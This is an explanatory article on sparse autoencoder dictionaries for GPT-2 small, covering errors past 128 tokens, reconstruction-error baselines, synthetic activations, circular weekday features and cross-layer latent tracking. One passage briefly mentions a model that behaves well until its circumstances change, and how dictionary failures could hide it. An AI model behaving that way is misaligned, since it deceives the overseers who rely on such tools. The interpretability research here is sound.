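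Most of Anders and Bloom's replacements made the later activations slightly shorter. Replacing layer 0 made all of them longer, and the activations entering layer 11 usually got longer whichever layer they replaced. The later dictionaries tended to reconstruct the altered activations less accurately, and in most cases more of their latents fired. The layer 9 dictionary did badly after a replacement at any earlier layer, and the layer 3 dictionary did particularly badly after a replacement at layer 2.

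These results support the worry that inserting several dictionaries at once would make errors build up, but they don't include the loss for that case. Anders did not want to dwell on the results without understanding them better, but guessed that layer 9 might do something essential that all the earlier dictionaries fail to capture.

### Why the layer 0 dictionary fails

Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau gave the clearest explanation of the length problem in 2024, after a few days of work on the layer 0 dictionary. No transformer block has acted on this dictionary's input, so they could list every vector it can receive. The 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions give about 51 million combinations, of which 6.4 million fall within the first 128 positions.

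Chughtai and Lau looked for latents that encode position by averaging each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and taking the highest average as its score. Only about 50 of the 24,576 latents scored appreciably. Each is active over a range of neighbouring positions, where its activation rises to a peak and then falls. Fewer latents than positions are enough because the vectors for neighbouring positions are nearly parallel, and the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicate latents. Within the training length, a token activates some latents for the token itself, at about the same strength wherever it appears, and some weaker ones for its position.

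The encoder's arithmetic shows how this goes wrong later in the text. Let $t$ be the token vector, $p$ the position vector and $w$ a latent's encoder column. Before the ReLU, the latent's score is

$$t\cdot w + p\cdot w + c,$$

where the constant $c$ combines the two biases. Training adjusted $w$ and $c$ so that the sum came out well for the first 128 position vectors. The other 896 never appeared, so nothing in training restricted the second term for them.

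A made-up latent for arrows might have a constant of −2, a token term of 5 for "->" and 0.5 for the word fragment "leep", and a position term between −0.3 and 0.3 at every position in training. "leep" then scores at most −1.2, so the latent does not fire on it, while "->" scores about 3. If the position term is 2 at position 600, "->" scores 5, which is too strong, and "leep" scores 0.5, so the latent fires on a token unrelated to arrows.

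Chughtai and Lau observed this mistake in a real latent, which should respond to arrows but also fires on "leep" late in a text. More generally, the latents for a given token were stable up to position 128. After that they became noisy, latents that had been inactive for that token switched on, and the active position latents often belonged to much earlier positions. The reconstruction therefore lacks the true position vector, for which the dictionary has no latent, and contains spurious directions. Its error was larger than that of a random vector of similar length.

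They suspected that a little further training on longer texts might be enough to repair the dictionary.

### Does position also explain the later layers?

A commenter on the tests by Anders and Bloom had already suggested that the dictionaries could not represent the position vectors, and proposed adding the correct vector back after reconstruction. Anders agreed that this probably explained most of the layer 0 dictionary's error but doubted that it explained the errors of the others. Activations at layer 0 have about a tenth of the norm of those at any later layer, so the raw position vector is only a small part of the input to later dictionaries. Anders thought the proposal was worth testing, though it might well not work for a layer 0 dictionary whose latents mix token and position.

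The error at layer 3 is too large to be just the missing position vector. But a small unfamiliar component can cause a large error if it pushes many latents over their thresholds, since each of them then adds its direction to the reconstruction. The model's blocks also read the position vector and can write new position signals into the stream, and these may be much larger than the original vector.

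OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives evidence that position is still prominent at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Across various dictionaries for that layer, the two densest latents were always the same. One fires more strongly on later tokens and is active on about 40% of tokens, while the other fires more strongly on earlier tokens and is active on about 35%. OpenAI also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present by then. That could make a dictionary gradually worse over a text, but it would not explain a sudden failure at the length Bloom chose.

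*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a study from February 2025, examined Bloom's dictionaries and a new set, covering all twelve layers, with a fixed number of active latents. Average latent activation rose and fell with position, in about two cycles over a text for most layers of the new set and four for layers 1 to 3. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small's position vectors trace a helix, which could produce this pattern. Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removed the pattern. This is consistent with a position signal that reaches every layer, but both changes also damage the language model. Like Bloom's, the new dictionaries were trained on 128-token sequences, so most of each curve lies outside their training range.

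Another commenter thought that position was only part of the problem. In their view, an encoder has to tell many overlapping features apart, and on unfamiliar input it can no longer separate them from noise. The two explanations are compatible, because position could be what makes the input unfamiliar. The position vectors are a convincing cause for layer 0 and probably for the next few layers. They are a less convincing cause for late layers, where the dictionaries keep working somewhat longer and nobody can list all the possible inputs.

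### Models with rotary position embeddings

Marks ran the same check on one of his own dictionaries, for layer 1 of Pythia-70M, and found no such failure, although he too had trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which add no position vector to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates the two vectors whose match decides how much one token attends to another. The angle grows with a token's position, so the match depends on how far apart the tokens are. Position 500 therefore adds no vector that was missing from the first 128 positions, though attention can still write some information about position into the stream.

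The position scheme was not the only difference in Marks's comparison. He had also trained on sequences of varying length, padded on the left to 128 tokens, which could also have helped. One commenter thought the problem came from combining learned position embeddings with short training texts, and that changing either would fix it.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a large set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, gives an idea of how position usually affects reconstruction error in a model with rotary position embeddings. For residual-stream dictionaries at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error rose quickly over the first few tokens and then gradually levelled off. The test measured how error varies within a sequence and doesn't establish how the dictionaries would perform on sequences longer than those they were trained on.

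Researchers also disagreed about what the failure means for sparse autoencoders. One commenter was pleasantly surprised that the dictionaries did so well within their training range, but took the results as more evidence that the method fails on even slightly unfamiliar data. Such failures would make it harder to detect a model that behaves well until its circumstances change. Another replied that unusual behaviour need not involve unusual activations. The activations at GPT-2 small's late positions are clearly unusual, so the failure there is a poor guide to whether a dictionary would fail on new behaviour at familiar positions.

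### Working with longer texts

Splitting a long text works only if it is done before running GPT-2 small. Splitting the saved activations afterwards does not help, because the model has already added the position vectors for later positions. A beginning-of-sequence token takes up one of the 128 places. Each passage also loses the text before it, so splitting can't be used to study how the model uses information from 300 tokens back. In that case, a user can run the whole text and apply the dictionary only to the first 128 positions, leaving the activations at later positions unchanged.

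The extra margin in late layers is a poor reason to use the SAEs on longer contexts. That margin is based mainly on average error and loss, which can stay acceptable while individual latents fire on the wrong tokens. The 128-token examples on Neuronpedia won't show these mistakes either.

OpenAI found that at layers where the first position's vector is extremely long, replacing it with its reconstruction harms the model's predictions more than replacing other tokens' vectors does, even though its relative reconstruction error is lower. This is probably because later tokens' attention relies on that long vector, so it is safer to leave the first position unchanged.

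Newer dictionaries for GPT-2 small can have the same limit. Every dictionary in the 2025 layer 8 set used by Leask and colleagues, regardless of size, was trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens.

An older set of dictionaries covers GPT-2 small's full context of 1,024 tokens. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them for layers 2, 6 and 10 on 400,000 passages of that length from OpenWebText. Each starts with 46,080 latents, and one version learns to reconstruct the activations, as Bloom's do. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the accompanying paper, reports that this version raises the model's loss by 0.145 nats at layer 6, with 69 latents active per token. Bloom's layer 6 dictionary causes about the same rise with 50 latents, but on passages an eighth as long. The comparison is rough because the evaluation texts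 differ, but it suggests that a dictionary can handle learned position embeddings if its training includes them, though with more active latents.

Apollo's other two versions are trained to preserve the model's predictions, and need only 28 to 37 active latents for a similar or smaller rise in loss. The version trained on predictions alone reconstructs the activations at later layers much less accurately, so the model may be reaching the same predictions through different computations. The version trained on reconstruction is the closest replacement for Bloom's dictionaries on long texts. Like Bloom's, its layer 6 dictionary reads the stream entering layer 6, so the layer numbers match.

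## How reconstruction errors change the model's predictions

Bloom's dictionaries lose a little of each activation vector, even on the short web passages that suit them. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, found that reconstructions from Bloom's release changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random disturbances of the same size. If the lost part were noise that no later layer uses, the reconstructions should have changed the predictions no more than the random disturbances did.

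### Random points at the same distance

Gurnee ran 2 million tokens through GPT-2 small in 16,000 sequences of 128. At one layer at a time, Gurnee replaced every activation vector with a substitute, let the remaining layers run, and compared the new next-token probabilities with the originals. The measure was the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P$ holds the original probabilities, $Q$ holds those after the replacement, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows when $Q$ gives little probability to tokens that $P$ favoured.

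Gurnee mainly compared the reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original vector. The two have the same squared error, so the reconstruction term in Bloom's training loss is the same for both. Gurnee added controls to separate errors of length from errors of direction.

| Substitute for the original vector | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | high |
| Reconstruction, rescaled to the original length | slightly higher |
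| Random point at the same distance | much lower |
| Random vector at the same angle to the original, at either length | much lower |
| Original vector, shortened to the reconstruction's length | almost zero |

The last row shows that the reconstructions' short length, a known fault of L1-trained dictionaries, does almost no harm to the model's predictions by itself. The harm comes from the direction of the error. Rescaling the reconstruction made the predictions slightly worse because it moved the vector further from the original.

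KL values were higher for the reconstructions across the whole distribution, so the gap didn't come from a few extreme tokens. Next-token loss also rose two to four times as much for the reconstructions as for the random points.

Replacing every token in a passage might exaggerate the gap between the reconstruction and the random point. If a dictionary makes similar errors on neighbouring tokens, they could add up, while independent random errors would tend to cancel. Gurnee therefore replaced only the token at position 32 and followed the predictions for the next 16 tokens, averaging over the 16,000 sequences. All the KL values fell, but the reconstruction's KL was still more than twice the random point's at the replaced token and the next one, except at the next token in layer 11.

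Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. For single tokens at position 48, Gurnee compared the layer 6 reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions changed the model's predictions by an amount within the usual range for random points, but many others changed them far more.

Gurnee found no simple rule for which tokens have a large gap. The gap varied with position and was larger where the reconstruction was less accurate, but it correlated most strongly with the gap at other layers, so the dictionaries tend to do badly on the same tokens. The overall correlation between token frequency and the gap was about zero. The tokens with the largest average gap at layer 6 looked rare, which suggested that the model might know little about them, but averages over a few examples vary widely, so rare tokens turn up at both ends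 of any such ranking.

Gurnee repeated the test on dictionaries that another group had trained on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. These reconstructions were only 0.9 to 1.7 times as harmful as a random point, and more of the difference came from vector length. One would expect a smaller gap, since an attention block's output is only one addition to the residual stream.

### Why KL divergence and loss can disagree

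KL divergence depends on the probability of every token, while next-token loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. In the made-up example below, the correct token is "Mary".

| Next token | Original probability | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 40% | 40% |
| John | 40% | 10% |
| the | 10% | 40% |
| a | 10% | 10% |

The loss is 0.92 nats with either the original activations or their reconstruction, so by that measure the reconstruction is perfect. But the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is 0.42 nats, because the model's second most likely next token has changed.

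Averaging over tokens widens the disagreement between the rise in loss and the KL divergence, because changes in loss on different tokens can cancel, while KL divergence is never negative. If the next token in real text followed $P$ exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL divergence. But GPT-2 small's probabilities are only approximately right, so a replacement can move them away from $P$ and closer to the true probabilities. In an extreme example, the dictionaries in *ScopeSAE* (2026) lower the next-token loss below that of the unmodified model, yet their KL divergence is more than four times that of a TopK dictionary (495 against 109 in the paper's units). The paper explains that making predictions sharper still changes them. This is mathematically correct, but it also excuses a poor score for the paper's own method.

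Gurnee thought researchers should report KL divergence for their dictionaries because a faithful reconstruction should preserve all the model's probabilities. A commenter wasn't sure that anyone wants that much faithfulness. In the commenter's view, if the right token loses probability, the reconstruction has probably lost something interesting, but changes in how probability is divided among wrong tokens may be meaningless. Gurnee replied that KL divergence mostly ignores tokens to which the original model gave low probability, and that researchers need a good baseline to tell how much change counts as noise.

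### Competing explanations for the gap

An L1 penalty discourages latents that fire often, so a dictionary may omit features that are present on most tokens, and position is a good candidate. Gurnee put the rank of GPT-2 small's position vectors at about 20, meaning they vary along roughly 20 independent directions, so reconstructing position accurately could need about 20 active latents. Bloom's layer 1 dictionary averages fewer than 15 active latents per token to represent all features, including position. Features that occur together may also be omitted. Text about Central Park is also about New York City, New York State and the United States, and a dictionary with few active latents may drop some of these. Random noise blurs every feature a little, which may do less harm than deleting a few features.

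One commenter saw the result as tentative evidence in the dictionaries' favour. On this view, later layers take the dot product of the activation vector with many particular directions and ignore small values as interference. A random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, and its dot product with that direction is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, of its length. A random error of length 10 would therefore change each dot product by about 0.4, which the model might ignore, while an error of length 10 along one of the directions would change that dot product by 10. If a dictionary has found the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, all its errors will lie along those directions.

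Gurnee objected that, under this theory, reconstructions should be unusually harmful on every token, but the layer 6 test had found many tokens where they were not. The commenter had said they had thought about it for less than ten minutes and were less sure what to expect when the directions themselves are imperfect.

Shrinkage remains a possible cause despite the length controls. The L1 penalty reduces every active latent by roughly the same amount, so weak latents lose a larger share of their activation than strong ones, which changes the vector's direction as well as shortening it. For example, two latents at right angles might have correct activations of 10 and 3, while the dictionary returns 8 and 1. Rescaling the result to the original vector's length gives 10.4 and 1.3, which leaves the weaker latent at less than half its correct strength. Another commenter made a similar point, suggesting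 that Gurnee retest dictionaries after correcting the shrinkage by fine-tuning, because rescaling the whole vector isn't quite equivalent.

Gurnee himself raised the most damaging objection to his conclusion, that random points may be a bad baseline. If activations vary in only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the rest, half the squared length of a random disturbance has no effect on average, so it acts like a disturbance about 0.71 times as long. In GPT-2 small, the variance is spread very unevenly across directions. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction carries about 97% of the variance in the stream after block 6, where Bloom's layer 7 dictionary reads. A random disturbance puts on average only 1/768 of its squared length, or 0.13%, along that direction.

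Because of this unevenness, the GPT-2 dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.6% of the variance overall but left about 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Their dictionaries use TopK and different training text, so these percentages don't apply to Bloom's.

Gurnee also wondered whether the dictionaries needed more training, whether some features aren't single directions, and whether GPT-2 was unusual, since both sets of dictionaries he tested were for that model.

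### A more realistic baseline

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel were meanwhile measuring how GPT-2 small responds when its activations move by different amounts. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim pushed activations at layer 1 steadily further from their starting points. Around a real activation, the predictions barely changed at first, and in one set of runs this plateau lasted until the vector had turned by about 40°. A point drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations had no such plateau. Heimersheim tentatively attributed the plateau to error correction, because a model that stores features in superposition must suppress small amounts of interference. Pushing a real activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one.

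Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that second comparison. Moving from the current vector towards another adds some of the new vector and removes some of the current one. For example, moving from (10, 0) towards (0, 10) means moving along (−10, 10), so half of the step's squared length comes from removing the current vector. A dictionary's error doesn't necessarily remove any of the current vector, so comparing it with such a step is unfair.

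Their replacement baseline is the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations, so it does not use the current vector. They use this difference as the direction of the disturbance and call it a covariance-random mixture. A second version uses the difference between two real activations from unrelated tokens. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two of them is also such a sum, with some negative signs. Both baselines therefore point in directions along which real activations vary, which a uniformly random direction seldom does.

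They tested these baselines on the same amount of text as Gurnee, 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, and disturbed every position. Most of their detailed work was at the input to layer 6, where two real activations are on average 81.6 apart. The disturbances there ranged in length from 0 to 101. They reran some of the experiments on 15 million tokens and got the same results.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison on Bloom's dictionaries and confirmed that reconstructions change the model's predictions far more than random points at the same distance from the original activation, chosen evenly in all directions. Their new baselines raised the KL divergence to about the level of the reconstructions, and they concluded that the errors were no longer "pathologically high". The match was close at layer 6 for dictionaries with a range of L0 values, but it varied considerably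 from layer to layer. The cause of this variation is an open question in Lee's forum version of the paper, and could be the baseline, the dictionaries or the layers themselves.

The very long vector at the first position of each text could have distorted the covariance-based baseline. If the covariance included these vectors, most of each random displacement would lie along a single dominant direction. The paper doesn't mention excluding them. However, only about one in 64 pairs of real activations would include a first-position vector, and the two baselines gave almost the same KL divergence at layer 6, so these outliers probably don't explain the result.

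The reply resolves the puzzle, but inserting a middle-layer dictionary still worsens the model's predictions by about 0.15 nats. Noise that the model ignores should do less harm than a realistic disturbance of the same size. Bloom's reconstruction errors do about as much harm, which suggests that the part of the activations the autoencoders miss matters to the model roughly as much, for its length, as the activations' ordinary variation does. Gurnee's measurements were right, but they don't show that sparse autoencoders make an especially bad kind of mistake.

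Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the directions of individual latents from Apollo Research's layer 6 dictionaries, choosing latents that were alive but inactive on the current text. Every group of latents had more effect than uniformly random directions. Whether they had more effect than the covariance-random mixture depended on the dictionary's type and L0, and latents from sparser dictionaries had more effect. The forum version suggests that sparser dictionaries may simply have directions that line up better with those along which activations vary most. Latents trained only to preserve the model's predictions had the least effect, which surprised Lee and Heimersheim, who had expected such training to find the directions that matter most.

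Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report saying he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions. The note does not apply to the finding of plateaus around real activations, which came from a separate comparison.

### Activations assembled from Bloom's latents

If a dictionary has found the model's real building blocks, an artificial activation assembled from them should affect the model as a real one does. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this with Bloom's layer 1 dictionary in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. For each of 1,000 ten-token prompts, they moved the real activation at the last token towards a target vector in 100 steps of length 0.5. At each step they measured how far the residual stream after the last block had moved from its original value. It typically changed slowly and then jumped, and they recorded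 the step with the steepest change.

The targets they compared included real activations from other prompts, random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and three kinds of synthetic activation. Each synthetic activation took the values of the latents active on the real prompt and assigned them to other latents. The simplest version chose the new latents at random. Another chose latents that fire about as often as the ones they replace. The most elaborate version also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

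The table gives the average step of steepest change and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A KS statistic of 0 means the jumps are distributed just as they are for real targets. In the last column, the 100 steps cover the whole distance to the target, however long it is.

| Target | Average step | KS, fixed steps | KS, steps scaled to distance |
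|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents matched for frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Matched for frequency and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, the results for the most elaborate version come close to those for real activations, and the jump comes well before it does for random points. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents", and that the relationships between the latents matter too. The last column, which removes the effect of distance to the target, weakens this conclusion. There, randomly chosen latents resemble real activations slightly better than the elaborate ones do, although the paper's text ranks the frequency-matched versions above the randomly chosen ones. Copying the angles may help largely because it puts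 the resulting vectors at a realistic distance from the starting point. In both columns, all three kinds of synthetic target do better than random points, so the latents carry some information about the directions GPT-2 small responds to.

The synthetic activations failed a second test. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each kind of vector towards a random point and recorded how far it went before the final layer shifted by a distance of 20. Plateaus, the regions where the final layer changes little, were flattest around real activations. They were no flatter around the most elaborate synthetic activations than around random points, and least flat around the frequency-matched ones. The dictionary's reconstruction error explained very little of this difference. The method for making synthetic activations must therefore be missing something about how real latents combine, and the researchers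 hadn't controlled for which latents tend to occur together. They studied one layer and one token position, in prompts far shorter than the training passages.

They measured distance at the last layer instead of KL divergence because KL divergence gave a step-shaped curve even when they moved the vector just before the model's final conversion to probabilities, where no later block could correct the change. Some of the flatness in the other studies' KL curves may therefore come from the measure itself.

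*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) likewise reports that natural activations sit in distinct regions towards which the model's layers pull nearby points, while synthetic activations with a similar distribution don't. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) finds that models treat candidate feature directions differently from baseline directions. However, it notes that plateaus could reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns stray vectors to the curved surface on which normal activations lie, rather than error correction of individual features.

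### The predictable part of the error

If a dictionary always fails on the same few directions, one can calculate its errors from its input. For example, if it omitted position, the error would contain the position signal, which is a fixed part of the activation vector. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested for this on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by fitting a matrix that predicts the error vector from the activation vector. The matrix predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A similar linear fit usually predicted the size of the error much better, at 70% to 95% of the variance.

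In the middle layers, the remainder, called nonlinear error, stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the predictable part shrank. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better procedure for choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part.

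When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. Both parts therefore matter to performance in those models.

GPT-2 small wasn't among the models they studied, and their dictionaries use JumpReLU or TopK instead of Bloom's ReLU with an L1 penalty. The penalty shortens reconstructions in a regular way, so a larger share of Bloom's errors is probably predictable. Shortening can't explain all of the predictable error, though. In Gemma Scope, where reconstructions are about 10% too short, the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation vector, and it would be near 1 if shortening were the only cause. The same fit needs only a 768 × 768 matrix per layer, so it would be easy to run on Bloom's release, and it would show which directions each dictionary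 misses.

Their results also suggest a limit to how much larger dictionaries could improve on Bloom's. Large dictionaries did badly on most of the tokens that small ones reconstructed badly, and Gurnee had similarly found that the same tokens were reconstructed badly at several layers of GPT-2 small. In Bloom's companion runs at layer 8, quadrupling the dictionary size removed only about a sixth of the rise in loss, which is consistent with such a limit. OpenAI had found that reconstruction error falls towards a floor above zero as dictionaries grow, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the cause of that floor as unresolved.

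Training on a narrower range of text is another way to reduce the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. These had smaller and less predictable errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, which suggests that the general-purpose ones had left out learnable clinical features. Bloom's dictionaries are also general-purpose, so they probably leave out many specialised features too.

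Most researchers who intervene on latents avoid this damage by adding the reconstruction error back, as SAELens allows. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did this while removing different combinations of latents, mainly in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a side analysis of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. With the error held fixed, the sum of the effects of single latents often predicted their joint effect well. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained, against 12% for randomly rotated directions in the same space. Such experiments can show what the latents do, but the model's answer still includes whatever GPT-2 small computes from the error, which no latent accounts for.

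## Studies that used the latents as a ready-made inventory

In many studies of GPT-2 small, researchers run the model as usual and record which of Bloom's latents fire on a copy of its activations, or they analyse the learned directions without running any text. They don't put the reconstructions into the model, so reconstruction error can't change its behaviour. But they still have to work with the dictionaries' 128-token limit, dead latents and labels written by language models.

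### How the release became a default

By 11 March 2024, less than six weeks after the release, Neuronpedia had expanded its first batch and had example pages and machine-written labels for about 300,000 latents, in effect the whole set. Hugging Face's page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, uses `gpt2-small-res-jb` and `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` as examples in its SAELens loading instructions, although neither has anything to do with Gemma. In May 2026 Mahdi Naser Moghadasi and Faezeh Ghaderi called the set the "de-facto reference release" for GPT-2 small in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

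Bloom's set covers every layer at one width. One line of code loads a dictionary, and every latent already has a page of examples. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their main analysis on a laptop in about twenty minutes. They chose layer 8 partly because they considered its latents among the best catalogued on Neuronpedia.

Citation counts probably understate how much researchers use the release. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) studied the layer 6 dictionary in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*. They called it by its Neuronpedia name, 6-RES-JB, credited the collection to papers by OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not cite Bloom's post.

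*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026) uses OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 small instead of Bloom's. They also cover all twelve layers, and each has about 32,000 latents, with exactly 32 active per token. *Shaped SAEs*, from the same month, still cites Bloom's release post.

The labels are the least dependable part of the package. Neuronpedia shows these for three latents in the layer 8 dictionary:

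| Latent | GPT-3.5's label | GPT-4o mini's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | words related to piers | locations or entities related to piers |
| 1623 | mentions of specific locations | terms related to reliability and metrics |
| 16278 | numeric values in a specific range | proper nouns, particularly names and locations |

The two models' labels match for the first latent but differ for the other two, where the newer labels score only 61 and 66 out of 100. Three latents are too few to estimate an error rate, but the disagreements are reason enough to read the example texts before relying on a label.

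### Weekdays, months and years in a ring

Most work with sparse autoencoders assumes that each feature is a single direction, which one latent can match. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used Bloom's dictionaries to look for exceptions. They call a feature irreducible if it occupies two or more dimensions and no rotation breaks it into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude together are reducible because they vary independently and could be two separate features. Breeds of dog are also reducible if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

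Points on a circle qualify because knowing a point's first coordinate narrows down the second, however the axes are rotated, and the points don't concentrate along any line. Engels and colleagues measured both properties. Their separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, over all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. A ring should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

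Their search of the layer 7 dictionary had three steps.

1. They compared the directions of all 24,576 latents by angle and sorted them into 1,000 clusters, about 25 latents in each on average.
2. They ran text through GPT-2 small and rebuilt each activation from one cluster's latents alone, skipping tokens on which none of them fired.
3. They plotted the rebuilt vectors along their main directions of variation and looked for shapes.

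They inspected about 500 clusters by hand. In one, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Two others had the months and the years of the twentieth century in order. The main direction of variation in each cluster only measures how strongly the cluster fires, so the circles appear in the second and third directions and the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues then ranked all 1,000 clusters automatically by the two indices. The weekday, month and year clusters came 9th, 28th and 15th. Combining the indices differently put them 8th, 105th and 12th, so checking only the top 100 would have missed the month cluster. The team found few other clear cases and couldn't tell whether GPT-2 small has few such features or the method overlooks them.

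Two latents can't reconstruct a circle on their own, even though two directions span a plane. A latent's activation is never negative, so two latents can only produce points in the wedge between their directions. In a toy experiment with one circle and two latents, the autoencoder solved this by using its decoder bias to shift the circle. Bloom's dictionaries have a single bias for the whole residual stream, so they can't shift each circle separately.

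The sparsity penalty also favours more latents. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and two latents point at right angles. A point halfway between them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it would need only 1. With one latent per weekday, each day needs a single active latent with an activation of 1. When the toy autoencoder had ten latents, their directions spread out around the circle, and no particular arrangement was better than another. Someone browsing Neuronpedia one latent at a time would therefore see several entries about parts of the week, but nothing to show that they form a circle.

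The circle plots show only the reconstruction from one cluster's latents, not the original activations. How the latents divide each circle, and whether the clustering groups them together, depends on this dictionary. GPT-2 small may not use the circles at all. When asked which day comes a given number of days after another, it answered 8 of 49 questions correctly, and it got 10 of 144 on the equivalent questions about months. Random guessing would get 7 and 12 on average. Engels and colleagues ran their causal tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which do much better at these questions. In Mistral, moving an activation around a circle found by clustering latents changed the answers almost as much as moving it around a circle fitted directly. The latents in that test came from a dictionary that Engels and colleagues had trained themselves.

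The study avoids most of the release's weak points. Every latent at layer 7 is alive, the clustering step uses no text, and the plots are coloured by the tokens themselves, so no machine-written label could have suggested the pattern. The study does not state the passage length for the GPT-2 step. Passages longer than 128 tokens would probably have blurred the plots, but they seem unlikely to have put the days in calendar order.

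Engels and colleagues had found that in Mistral, "very early" or "very late" on a given day moved its point towards the neighbouring day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states. When they moved an activation around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

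Time of day did shift the position on the circle, but by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases about weather produced shifts similar in size to those from time of day. Moving an activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far off the circle, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

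Gupta and colleagues didn't test GPT-2 small or any sparse autoencoder. If their result also holds there, it would favor Bloom's dictionaries, because one latent per day would describe the weekdays well and leave out only their order. The GPT-2 small plot already shows seven clumps with nothing between them.

### Following latents from one layer to the next

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, searched the whole set for related latents in neighbouring layers, much as Bloom's release post had suggested. They ran 10 million tokens of the Pile through GPT-2 small in 128-token sequences, encoded all twelve layers and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer. The result is a graph with about 300,000 nodes and more than 6 billion possible links.

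Their main measure was the Pearson correlation between two latents' activations across tokens. For the other measures, a latent was considered on when it reached at least 20% of its highest activation. Necessity is how often the earlier latent was on when the later one was, and sufficiency is how often the later one was on when the earlier one was. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens where both were on divided by the number where at least one was.

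Balcells and colleagues say a latent passes through to the next layer if it has a match there, meaning a latent that correlates with it at 0.95 or more. A latent with no match in the next layer disappears, and one with no match in the previous layer appears. A latent for "panic" passes through every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of latents appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers.

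This turnover depends heavily on the threshold. If the next dictionary splits a latent into two that each fire on half of its tokens, each half correlates with the original at only about 0.71. The original then counts as having disappeared, although both dictionaries cover the same tokens. An experimenter chose the threshold of 0.95 by reading random pairs of latents with their GPT-3.5 labels, judging whether each pair meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold until the answers settled. The choice therefore depends on labels that the same study shows to be unreliable.

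Dead latents, which Balcells and colleagues don't discuss, also complicate the counts, because a latent that never fires can't match anything in a neighbouring layer. A fifth of the latents in layers 0 and 2 are dead, so if the counts cover all 24,576 latents per layer, dead latents account for part of the turnover in the early layers. They can't explain the 80% in later layers, where every latent is alive.

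Latents that fire rarely also make the correlations noisy. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of latent pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer. A rerun with 100 million tokens changed the average correlation by only 0.0002, but nearly all pairs have correlations close to zero, so the average would barely reflect changes in the few pairs near 0.95.

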